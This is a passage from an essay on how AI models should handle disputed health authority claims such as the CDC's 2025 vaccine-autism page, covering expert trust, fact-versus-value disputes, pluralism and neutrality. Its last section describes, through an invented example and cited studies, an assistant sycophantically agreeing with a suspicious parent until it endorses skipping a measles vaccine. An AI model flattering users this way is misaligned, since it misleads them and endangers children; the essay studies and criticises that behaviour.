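The studies do not support the CDC's new wording. The pediatricians counted more than 40 high-quality studies by independent researchers in seven countries. One of the largest, *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid et al., 2019), followed more than 650,000 children in Denmark from their first birthday. About 6,500 of them were diagnosed with autism. Children who had the MMR vaccine were no more likely to be diagnosed than those who hadn't, and the same was true among children with an autistic brother or sister, who are at higher risk.

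The CDC is right that studies have not ruled out a link, but only in the sense that no study, however large, can show that an effect is exactly zero. The pediatrician Paul Offit, whom CNN quoted, pointed out that by the CDC's standard chicken nuggets might cause autism too, since nobody will ever disprove it. But a study can show how large the effect might be. Hviid and colleagues estimated that the vaccinated children's risk was 7% lower, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 15% lower to 2% higher. Even at the top of that range, the vaccine would add about one diagnosis for every 5,000 children.

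The evidence is most extensive for MMR, but "infant vaccines" covers many others. On its new page, the CDC raised questions about aluminium, an ingredient in several of them. In 2025, Danish researchers found no link between aluminium in childhood vaccines and any of 50 disorders, including autism. According to CNN, the CDC cited that study mainly to cast doubt on it, using details from a supplementary table, and left out the 2019 study. MMR contains no aluminium, so this argument doesn't apply to the vaccine the parent is asking about.

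### Three policies for an assistant

An assistant could defer to the official body, weigh the evidence for itself regardless of who presents it, or report the disagreement and say which side the evidence favours.

An assistant that deferred to the CDC would have told the parent on November 18, 2025 that vaccines do not cause autism, and two days later that nobody could be sure. It would still have had to choose between two CDC pages that contradicted each other. It would have changed its advice on rotavirus in January and changed it back in March, although no discovery about rotavirus prompted either change. If a parent doubted the CDC, the assistant would only be able to cite the CDC in response.

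An assistant must be very selective about overruling an official body that is usually right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency is right on 97 questions out of 100. An assistant that always defers makes 3 errors. If it instead overrules the agency whenever it thinks the evidence points the other way, it might catch 2 of the 3 mistakes but wrongly reject 4 pieces of good advice. It would then make 5 errors, and its users would have been better off with deference. If it wrongly rejected only 1, it would make 2 errors, and its users would be better off with the overruling. The assistant can be much less selective when the body is less reliable, because there are more mistakes to catch.

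An assistant should also defer to official bodies when their decisions determine the answer. The agency and the courts decide which vaccines the schedule lists, and therefore which ones most insurers must cover. If the parent asks whether the clinic will charge for the shot, the assistant should rely on those decisions, because a Danish study can't answer that question.

An assistant that weighs the evidence correctly answers whether vaccines cause autism both before and after November 19. But if it simply tells the parent that they do not, the parent, who has seen the CDC's page, now has two confident statements that conflict and no explanation for the conflict. The parent is likely to guess that the assistant is out of date or has taken a side. The assistant's judgement is also less independent than it looks, because it learned medicine largely from text that agencies, journals and doctors'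 associations wrote. If it has misread the studies, the parent has little chance of noticing.

Here is a reply that reports the disagreement and judges it:

> You're right that the CDC changed its page. In November 2025 it began to suggest that vaccines might cause autism. The American Academy of Pediatrics and state health officials objected, and I think the evidence clearly supports them. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no higher risk of autism after the MMR vaccine. The CDC, the pediatricians and the states all still recommend vaccination against measles.

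This is the best of the three for the parent, but it is easy to do badly. Without the sentence about where the evidence lies, the answer creates false balance by presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equally credible. Without the last two sentences, the parent might think officials are divided over the measles vaccine. The policy also gives some power to anyone who can publish an official-looking page, since each new page creates a disagreement to report. And it still carries the risks of weighing evidence, because the assistant must do that before saying who is right.

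An assistant should probably defer to official bodies on what the rules are, and start from their advice on most factual questions. When there is a specific reason to doubt that advice, such as an unexplained reversal or open opposition from other competent bodies, the assistant should report that reason and judge the advice for itself.

### How a non-expert can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how anyone could reasonably make such a judgement without being an expert, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice cannot check most of what two rival specialists say, and may not even follow it. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use all the same:

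1. the arguments the rivals offer, and how well each answers the other;
2. whether other experts agree with one or the other;
3. what people who can judge expertise think of them, including their credentials;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their past track records.

The November 2025 page does poorly on argument. A novice can see that "not ruled out" would apply to anything, and that the CDC left out one of the largest studies of the question. The page also does poorly on agreement, since even Marty Makary, who ran the Food and Drug Administration under Kennedy at the time, had said in a podcast interview that he did not think vaccines cause autism. Goldman warned that the number of people who agree proves little by itself, because a guru's followers add nothing if they would believe whatever the guru said. The researchers' agreement counts for more because they worked separately, as with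 the four agreeing bodies in the earlier calculation.

Outside appraisals are less decisive here. Judge Murphy called some of Kennedy's choices for ACIP "distinctly unqualified", but that ruling was about committee members, who did not write the web page. The ruling against the January schedule was about procedure, so it is not evidence that a rotavirus vaccine works. Still, skipping the usual review removes a safeguard, which is a reason to look more closely at the result.

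Both sides have interests that could bias them. Kennedy ran an anti-vaccine group before campaigning for office. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports that a CDC director, Susan Monarez, lost the job within a month for declining to support schedule changes that Kennedy wanted, which suggests how much pressure the staff were under. The American Academy of Pediatrics takes donations from vaccine makers, and its members are paid to give vaccines. A parent who discounts both sides could still look at the Danish research, which doesn't depend on either.

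Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Laypeople can sometimes check specialists' predictions without understanding how they were made, as when an eclipse occurs on the predicted date. The CDC had earned a good deal of trust by this test over the decades. But its record came from people and procedures, which can change while the name on the website stays the same. That record is a fair guide to pages the old staff wrote, but a much weaker guide to a page that, by Daskalakis's account, surprised the agency's own scientists. Some autism researchers expected more unreliable statements to follow, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*.

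Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, was more optimistic about laypeople. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can judge whom to believe on a question such as climate change. The layperson first asks how expert the speakers are, from people with no training up to leading researchers in the exact field. The layperson then checks their honesty by looking for conflicts of interest, past fraud and misleading quotations. The third test is what Anderson called epistemic responsibility, which includes submitting work to other experts for review and answering criticism instead of repeating refuted claims. Finally, the layperson checks whether the speakers who pass these tests agree with one another.

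Anderson's criteria lead to the same verdict on the autism page, but they may not persuade this parent. Ranking people by expertise means accepting degrees, journals and professorships as signs of knowledge, and someone who thinks the whole establishment is lying won't accept them. An assistant would do better to start with tests that don't require trust in the establishment. The parent can check directly that the CDC passed over a major study.

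### Which of these tests a language model can apply

A language model differs somewhat from Goldman's novice. It can follow and explain a technical paper, but it has never examined a patient and cannot check an expert's prediction of an eclipse by watching the sky.

| Evidence | What a model can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Read the studies and check whether each side answers the other | It may take fluent writing for sound reasoning |
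| Agreement | Collect the positions of many organisations in minutes | A hundred copies of one press release can look like a hundred opinions |
| Appraisals and credentials | Look up qualifications, endorsements and court findings | It still has to decide whose appraisals count |
| Interests and honesty | Find declared funding, and compare quotations with their sources | Private pressure on officials leaves little trace in public text |
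| Track records | Compare old statements with later results, if it has the documents | Its memory of who advised what, and when, is poor |

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the last of these limits in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They collected successive versions of clinical guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points on which an older and a newer version differ. When asked what the older guideline had recommended in its own year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as when asked about the current one. A model that recalls an agency's 2015 advice incorrectly cannot assess from memory how that advice turned out, so an assistant should look up the evidence Goldman considers best.

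### Which authorities models name, and how they handle revised guidelines

There is little good evidence on which authorities assistants cite. Washington and Yilma, in *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources*, describe a small test at KFF in which Yilma asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about 11 false claims in November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024. At first ChatGPT named agencies such as the CDC only on COVID-19 and vaccines, and otherwise told users to consult trusted sources without naming any. By 2024 it named specific institutions on a wider range of health topics. Gemini went from naming institutions on most questions to giving general links on some. Copilot cited public health bodies throughout, along with news articles and research.

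One person ran this test, and KFF warns against generalising from it. It also predates the changes at the CDC, so it cannot show how current assistants have responded to them. The change in ChatGPT would have looked like a clear improvement in 2024, because naming an agency gave the user something to check. But by late 2025, an assistant that kept naming the agency without reading its page would have been sending worried parents to the wrong answer.

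When Guan and colleagues asked GPT-5 about current advice in revised guidelines, it chose the up-to-date recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. Models did worse on more recent guidelines, and their accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping at the date their training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer advice appears less often in the training text because other authors have had less time to cite it. Search tools did not reliably fix this, and their effect ranged from a loss of about 3% to a gain of about 14%. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may well do better.

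Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions. For each revision, they gave the models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, so the models didn't have to recall the change, and asked for current advice. A language model acting as judge scored the answers against written criteria. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but included the whole revision in only 77.9%. Incomplete answers often left out a condition, such as who qualifies for the treatment. Some of these omissions are trivial, but others matter. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in a sample weighted towards difficult cases, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete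 answers clinically wrong.

Qwen3-4B retained old advice in 3.0% of its answers when the new guideline had added a recommendation, but in 10.7% when the guideline had changed how strong or certain a recommendation was, and in 9.2% when it had narrowed the group of patients. The changes in the January 2026 schedule were largely of the last two kinds. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence reduced the share of answers that retained old advice from 5.9% to 4.3% overall, but did not significantly increase how often it incorporated the full revision.

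### Refusing a bad revision and missing a good one

Both groups of researchers count the newest guideline as the right answer. That is reasonable for most clinical guidelines, but the same rule would penalize an assistant for rejecting the CDC's 2025 page. An assistant can just as easily make the opposite mistake of relying on outdated guidance. In December 2025, an assistant with no information from after October would have correctly told parents that vaccines do not cause autism, but only because it lacked the update. It would also miss a good revision, such as a new warning about a drug.

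A test can distinguish judgement from stale knowledge or full deference if it includes both good and bad revisions. Suppose there are 100 of each. An assistant with stale knowledge adopts none of them, and a fully deferential one adopts them all. The stale assistant would get a perfect score if the test included only bad revisions, as would the deferential one if it included only good ones. Only an assistant with some judgement would adopt, say, 90 of the good revisions and 10 of the bad.

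In a single conversation, the user can check whether the assistant describes the new advice accurately before departing from it. A reasoned refusal also explains what evidence the agency gave, why that evidence falls short, and what finding would change the answer. An assistant that missed the revision can't supply any of this. An assistant that has read the CDC's page could tell the parent that its answer would change if a large, well-conducted study found clearly more autism among vaccinated children, and that the CDC has not produced such a study.

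Unlike the change to the autism page, the April 2020 reversal on masks passes the test. It was based on new studies of spread by people without symptoms, which bore directly on who should wear a mask. An assistant that kept advising healthy people against masks would have been ignoring a good revision, however much the change annoyed the public.

The January 2026 schedule is harder to judge than either. The officials who wrote it argued that comparable countries recommend fewer vaccines for all children, and that leaving more choice to parents might restore trust. The Congressional Research Service found that their assessment contained limited evidence about how common the diseases are in the United States, and almost none about its health care system. An assistant can call that a serious weakness. But the Service also noted that Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden made different decisions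 on rotavirus vaccine, though the disease was about equally common in all four before vaccination. Health authorities can accept the same studies and still disagree about whether to recommend a vaccine to everyone, so an assistant has less reason to call the schedule false than to call the autism page false.

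## Separating disputes over facts from disputes over values

Studies can estimate how many babies the rotavirus vaccine keeps out of hospital and how many it harms. Somebody then has to decide how many avoided hospital stays justify one rare but serious side effect, and whether officials or parents should make that choice. A recommendation combines the evidence with a judgement about which risks are acceptable and who should bear them.

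Many grievances are about an institution's value judgements. A mother who says "they closed the schools and my daughter never caught up" may accept everything the health agency said about the virus but object that officials protected older people at children's expense. An assistant that replies with facts about transmission wrongly assumes that she disputes them.

Agencies invite this confusion when they present a decision as dictated by science, because anyone who dislikes the decision then seems forced to reject the science. To the extent that worries about supply shaped the early advice against masks, officials were judging that hospital staff should be protected first. If they had presented the advice that way, many people would have agreed, and the rest could have argued about priorities instead of concluding later that the agency had lied.

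### How much evidence is enough?

Values also affect whether scientists treat a claim as established. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner would demand far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

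A little algebra makes the point more exact. Let p be the probability that a drug is safe, H the harm of approving a dangerous drug, and L the loss from rejecting a safe one. Approval has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × H < p × L, which means p > H / (H + L).

Suppose two people agree that a drug is 95% likely to be safe. One thinks approving an unsafe drug would be 99 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, so she thinks the regulator should be more than 99% sure before approving it, and she would reject it. The other thinks it would be only 9 times as bad, so 90% is enough for him and he would approve it. Neither has made a factual error, and showing them the trial data again won't resolve their disagreement.

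Heather Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that value judgements also enter into the research itself. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, and regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote. Classifying all borderline growths as cancerous risks needlessly strict regulation, while classifying them all as harmless risks leaving the public exposed. Douglas argued that scientists should weigh these consequences when classifying such growths, but should never let their values lead them to see what they want to see.

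Critics of this argument would leave the value judgments to others. Richard Jeffrey held that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to accept, and Isaac Levi held that deciding what to believe differs from deciding how to act. Rudner had already replied that a scientist who states a probability also accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. That reply seems rather weak, since a scientist who reports "between 90% and 97%" leaves most of the ethical choice open. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Tobias Henschen (2021) argues that Rudner's defenders, including Douglas, have not refuted either objection.

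The argument that scientists make value judgments is more convincing for agencies than for science in general. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (Steele 2012) concedes that critics were right about Rudner's original version, but argues anew for its conclusion in the case of scientists who advise policymakers. An official who reads a table of tumour counts never sees the borderline slides, so the pathologists' choices about them look like data to the official.

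An assistant can follow Jeffrey's advice more closely than an agency can. The CDC has to publish one schedule for millions of families, but an assistant can give one parent the estimate, say how uncertain it is and ask which outcome worries them most. It shouldn't use probabilities to avoid a direct answer, though. If a parent asks whether the measles vaccine is safe, the assistant should say "yes" and then give the numbers that justify it.

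### A worked example: requiring measles vaccine for school

Suppose the parent from the opening example adds, "And they had no right to keep my son out of school until he'd had the shot." This sentence raises questions of fact, law and value.

| Question | Kind | What an assistant may say |
|---|---|---|
| Does the vaccine prevent measles? | Fact, settled | Yes. Two doses are about 97% effective |
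| How often does it cause harm? | Fact, well measured | Fever is common. A seizure caused by fever follows roughly one dose in 3,000 to 4,000 and rarely does lasting harm. Severe allergic reactions are about one in a million |
| Do school requirements raise vaccination rates? | Fact, size uncertain | Probably, but by how much depends on exemptions and enforcement |
| May a state impose one? | Law | Generally yes. The US Supreme Court upheld school vaccine requirements in 1922. Exemptions differ by state, so the assistant should look up the parent's own |
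| How many families is it right to overrule to prevent one case? | Value | The main considerations on each side, without presenting either answer as a scientific finding |
| Who should bear the burden? | Value | Who gains and who loses: the vaccinated child takes the small risk, babies too young for the vaccine share the benefit, and an excluded child loses schooling over a parent's decision |

The third question shows that a factual question can remain open without becoming a matter of values. California stopped accepting personal-belief exemptions for schoolchildren in 2016, and the share of kindergartners behind on required vaccines fell from about 10% in 2013 to about 5% in 2017. But the state had also made exemptions harder to get in 2014 and pressed schools to stop admitting children who were behind on their shots, so nobody can credit the whole fall to the 2016 law. An assistant should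 report that uncertainty as a gap in the evidence.

No evidence could answer the fifth question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a requirement leads 1,000 reluctant families to vaccinate and prevents 20 cases of measles. The state has then overruled 50 families for each case prevented. One person finds that clearly acceptable and another finds it outrageous, though both accept the figure. Better research might change the figure to 30 or 80, which would matter to people who were nearly undecided, but it couldn't establish how bad it is to overrule a family.

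A reply might read:

> Your state can generally require the measles vaccine for school, though I'd need to know where you live to check the exemptions. The vaccine works very well and serious reactions are rare. You could accept these facts and still oppose the rule, because whether they justify keeping a child out of class is a question of values. Supporters want to protect babies who are too young to be vaccinated. Opponents say parents should make medical decisions, and that a child shouldn't lose schooling because of those decisions.

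The last sentence is the most useful for this parent, who may believe that objecting to the rule requires doubting the vaccine. It also helps the complaint, because a legislator can take an objection to compulsion seriously without having to argue about autism.

### Three forms of pluralism

Value pluralism is the view that reasonable people can hold different basic values and that no single ranking settles their differences. AI researchers have tried to build it into their systems and measure it. The usual starting point is *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which proposed three forms of pluralism.

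Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. The reply above attempts this on a small scale. Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a viewpoint the user specifies, as when a parent asks for help writing to a legislator from a libertarian position. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population would. This is useful for simulating a survey but a poor way to advise individuals. If 30% of a population opposed school requirements, three in ten parents would hear only the case against them, and the rest would hear only the case for them.

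*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the first form with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own views, voted on one another's statements and rated how well replies from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its members gave the reply an average of at least 4 out of 5. On gun control they found six viewpoints, so a reply that covered two of them would score 0.33. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 across all the questions. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models had covered it raised the score to only 0.69. These models are now old, and some participants may have marked a reply down because it also represented their opponents, but the replies probably left out many viewpoints.

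The same study compared coverage with an earlier measure of perceived political slant and found that people tended to see models that covered more viewpoints as more slanted (the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41). Seven models and 15 questions are too few to establish a pattern. Still, a bland centrist reply could easily seem neutral while representing hardly anyone's views, so a developer that tests only for apparent neutrality may reward such replies.

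Tests on health questions were no more encouraging. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) collected situations such as "Abstain from vaccination" and listed values that bear on each one, in this case health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. The best result among eight older models covered about 41% of the listed values. Asking a model to be pluralistic worked better than Modular Pluralism, in which a main model combines comments from smaller models trained to represent different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to cover several perspectives.

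Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* that models covered fewer viewpoints once the user had revealed a belief. People who complain nearly always reveal one, so they would tend to get narrower answers. The data came from about 1,200 Reddit threads, and Mundada and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are not typical of the public. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from online debates, shows that models overestimate how many viewpoints a discussion contains and misread concessions, in which a speaker grants a point before disagreeing. For example, a model that misread "I know the vaccine works, but the state shouldn't force it on us" would start defending the vaccine to someone who already accepts that it works.

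The training that turns a language model into an assistant affects the three forms differently. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that training makes a model less likely to give different answers on different occasions and more likely to give one longer answer that combines several. That suits a parent who asks only once. Training can also make models harder to steer. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared three families of models before and after standard instruction training, on tasks such as predicting one person's opinions from examples. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in only 7. An alternative training method mostly restored what the models had lost.

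### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that an assistant cannot avoid these choices by staying out of politics, because a moderate answer is also a political position and declining to answer tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even a commitment to tolerance favours some doctrines over others. Models also learn from text and ratings produced by people with political views. But Fisher and colleagues, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, argue that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so developers can still approximate it.

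"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" describes eight ways to approximate neutrality. In a single reply, an assistant can refuse, give related information without answering, present the reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label the bias. Across all its replies, it can treat every user alike, mirror each user's leanings, or publish an account of its biases. A society can also have many differently biased assistants and let people choose among them. Each approach has a drawback. For example, refusal is easy to understand, but it may keep people from learning their rights.

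Mirroring users' views is a bad way to respond to grievances. Fisher and colleagues count it as a form of neutrality because it respects what each user wants, but they acknowledge that it may reinforce users' biases. An assistant that mirrors would agree with a parent who thinks officials lie about everything, which is sycophancy. Treating users alike is much better, since a Democrat and a Republican who ask about the same school rule should get the same facts and the same range of values. Developers can check for this, and OpenAI has published its own test of political bias.

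Fisher and colleagues tested models available in early 2025 and found that some presented several viewpoints where the researchers wanted a direct answer. On questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its replies. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o labelled all the replies, including its own, and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75% of the time. The researchers also used their own judgment to decide which questions deserved a direct answer.

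### Objections to pluralism

Pluralism can turn into false balance, and auditors have already found false balance in chatbots' health answers. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledged the danger in their roadmap and suggested stating how much support or certainty each answer has. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, propose measuring two things at once:

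coverage = supported views that the reply includes / all supported views

validity = supported views that the reply includes / all views in the reply

If people support four views and a reply offers six, including three of those four, its coverage is 75% (three of four) but its validity is only 50% (three of six). So an assistant can't improve its validity by adding opinions that nobody holds.

This helps less with popular falsehoods. A "supported" view here is one that people hold or consider defensible, and plenty of people believe that vaccines cause autism. The roadmap has a similar gap. It counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree", although it allows developers to add further restrictions. Popularity is some evidence that a value deserves a hearing, but it is very weak evidence about what causes autism.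 An assistant should therefore establish what facts it can before surveying values, and include only views that are consistent with those facts. For example, it could include the view that a vaccine shouldn't be required because parents should decide, but not the view that it shouldn't be required because it causes autism.

That remedy assumes that facts and values can be separated, which some philosophers dispute. Douglas calls the line between scientific and other values porous, and everyday words often mix fact and value. "The vaccine is safe" contains a value judgement because "safe" means that the risk is acceptable, and "serious reaction" depends on somebody's decision about what is serious. An assistant can often respond by replacing the word with the facts behind it. "About one dose in 3,000 to 4,000 causes a seizure from fever" still reflects choices about what to count, but it lets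 the parent judge whether the vaccine is safe enough. Some questions are still clearly factual, such as whether Danish children who had the vaccine were diagnosed with autism more often than those who had not.

The objection that someone must decide which views are reasonable is harder to answer. Fisher and colleagues take the idea of reasonable pluralism from the political philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague. A survey doesn't remove the problem because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, the result depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible. Checking the facts rules out some views, but not a cruel value that rests on no factual mistake. Developers have to decide for themselves which views are reasonable, and the public has little say in the decision. They can at least publish their criteria and apply them equally to both political sides,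 and an assistant can explain a position it won't endorse when a user asks about it.

### Should assistants promote trust in institutions?

Some people would go further and have assistants encourage trust in public bodies. Trust resembles what economists call a public good, a benefit that people share whether or not they helped to provide it. When most people follow sound advice in an epidemic, the disease also spreads more slowly among those who ignore it. Households that trust their water company don't each need to test their water. Each person who withdraws trust bears only part of the resulting harm, so a society may end up with less trust than it needs, and an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could help to restore it.

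The argument works only for trust that an institution deserves. British courts trusted the Post Office's computer records, and people went to prison as a result. If Australians had trusted Robodebt more, more of them would have paid debts they didn't owe. An institution also has less reason to behave well if people trust it regardless of its conduct.

Democracies also rely on distrust. Constitutions divide power, and laws provide for audits, appeals and a free press, because the people who wrote them expected some officials to abuse their positions. Somebody has to use these safeguards, and that vigilance is also a public good. A sub-postmaster who spent years disputing a shortfall bore most of the burden, while every other sub-postmaster gained when the fault came out. If people undersupply trust because others share the benefit, they probably undersupply complaints for the same reason.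 The public-good argument therefore gives an assistant no general reason to favour trust over suspicion. Suspecting everything is no better, since a person who disbelieves every agency can't tell which failures need attention.

Steering trust may also be manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's judgement. Explaining to the parent how researchers monitor vaccine safety might increase their trust, which is fine if the explanation is true and relevant. Leaving out the CDC's revised autism page because it would lower their trust is different, since the omission works only while the parent doesn't notice it. A disclaimer wouldn't fix this. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which politically biased models influenced people's decisions even when those people knew about the bias.

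Promoting trust would also defeat its own purpose. Suppose an assistant vouches for an agency 95% of the time when the agency is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Its endorsement therefore multiplies the odds that the agency is right by 9.5, the likelihood ratio. If the developer tunes the assistant to be more reassuring, so that it also vouches for the agency 80% of the time when the agency is wrong, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Users who knew this would have almost no reason to listen to the assistant, and those who didn't would trust it far too much. Governments would also have an interest in asking for such tuning, particularly when they had something to hide.

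An assistant doesn't need to exaggerate a public institution's record, even in an emergency, when a little exaggeration might save a life and the case for an exception is strongest. If a wildfire is approaching and a resident distrusts the county, the assistant can say "this office has been wrong before, and you should still leave now". Inductive risk, the harm that would follow from being wrong, justifies this urgent advice on uncertain evidence, because staying may be fatal while an unnecessary evacuation means a night away from home.

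## How an agreeable assistant makes distrust grow

An assistant can exaggerate an institution's failings as easily as its merits, and it can do so without saying anything false. It only has to go along with a suspicious user for a few messages. Each round of such a conversation has five steps:

1. The user makes an accusation.
2. The assistant infers from the wording which answer the user would like.
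3. It confirms the accusation, or leaves out a reason to doubt it.
4. The user treats the reply as evidence from an independent source.
5. The user's next message makes a broader accusation, and the process starts again.

### The parent's conversation, continued

Suppose the assistant answers the parent's first message by saying that agencies do sometimes play down reports that embarrass them, which is true in general. The parent had said only that nobody called back, but now writes that the CDC buried the report about their son. The assistant replies, again correctly, that many reactions to vaccines never get reported. The parent concludes that vaccines injure far more children than the CDC admits, and the assistant says that many parents share this worry. When the parent then writes that they are going to cancel their daughter's measles vaccine, which is due on Thursday, the assistant replies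 that parents know their children best.

In four messages, a complaint about an unreturned call has become a reason to leave a second child unprotected. The assistant's replies contain few factual errors, but they leave out two important points. Nobody had shown that the CDC ever received the report. Missing reports also matter less than the parent thinks, because studies that compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children, like the Danish one on autism, don't depend on parents filing reports.

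The parent may feel that the assistant has confirmed the accusation four times. If the parent assumes each reply is twice as likely when the accusation is true as when it is false, four replies raise a 50% probability to about 94%. But if the assistant would agree 90% of the time whether or not the accusation was true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the replies provide no evidence.

### How often assistants agree or hold back

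*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in Science in March 2026, shows how common such agreement is in personal matters. They tested 11 models on more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of conduct. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

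The endorsement can be indirect. An article from Stanford University (2026) describes a user who asked a model whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The user could easily have concluded that the deception was fine, although the model never said so.

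Some of the gap between models and people could be honest disagreement, because a model might be more lenient than Reddit's readers. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by comparing each model with itself. The researchers asked seven models to comment on the actions of "the narrator" in 200 posts from the same forum, then sent each post again as if the user had written it. Models that had criticised the narrator often didn't criticise the user for the same actions. The share of critical judgements they withheld ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3. The reverse was much rarer. GPT-5, for example, withheld 40.6% of its critical judgements but turned only 3.5% of its favourable ones into criticism.

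The researchers repeated the comparison with 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, some of which contained misinformation. Here the models almost never went from disagreeing with a stranger to fully agreeing with the user. More often, they found some merit in the opinion or took no position. Llama softened 46.8% of its disagreements into partial agreement, and GPT-4o, the least affected model, softened 13.2%.

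One weakness of this comparison is that the researchers asked the models to comment on the stranger's post but sent the user's post without any question. A model might reasonably respond as if a user who shares an opinion wants to talk about it rather than have it judged. This matters less for the quarrels, because people post those to find out whether they were wrong. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and they may be more frank.

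### What a user's anger adds

Li and colleagues next tested whether a user's mood made a difference. They left the post unchanged but added a note saying that the user had recently been feeling one of seven emotions. For the quarrels, a note about loneliness raised the share of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and a note about distress raised it by 10.3. Even a note about joy raised it by 7.8 points, so models may withhold criticism partly in response to emotional information of any kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest increases, at 17 to 25 points.

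Anger is the emotion most relevant to grievances. For the quarrels, its average effect was roughly 8 to 10 points, between those of joy and distress. For unpopular opinions that GPT-4o had disagreed with when they were presented as a stranger's, a note that the user was angry raised the share of replies that took no position by 63.2 points. That figure comes from fewer than 40 posts, because GPT-4o seldom disagreed outright. The effect also varies greatly between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's positions on the opinions barely changed whatever the emotion.

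The anger in this experiment was a general mood with no stated connection to the post. Someone complaining about a tax office is angry about what they are describing, and a model might respond to that differently. How the model learns of the emotion can matter too. Claude withheld more criticism when users mentioned their distress in the conversation than when the same information appeared in a background note.

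Replies that took no position often sounded attentive. In one case, a user accused political groups of hypocrisy, citing hostile online comments. Models answered that online discussions can become heated but ignored the charge of hypocrisy. Other replies restated the opinion and called the issue complex, offered comfort instead of an assessment, or changed the subject with a question. If the parent writes "they lie about everything" and the assistant replies that trust in institutions is a complex issue, the parent hears no objection and may even hear approval, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpreted neutral replies as agreement.

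### Why careful reasoning does not prevent it

It would be comforting to think that only gullible people are at risk. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed mathematically that a perfectly logical person can be misled too, if they assume that the assistant's examples are a fair sample of the world. Let h be a hypothesis, d₀ what the person knew beforehand, and d₁ an example from an assistant that picks examples to fit whatever the person suggests. Then

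average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Over the conversation, each person becomes more certain that the hypothesis is true or that it is false, but the average belief in it stays the same. Suppose 100 people each think there is a 30% chance that an agency hid some reports. After many exchanges with such an assistant, about 30 of them will be nearly certain that it did, and about 70 will be nearly certain that it did not. The average is still 30%. This would happen whether or not the agency had hidden anything, because the facts about the agency never affected the examples.

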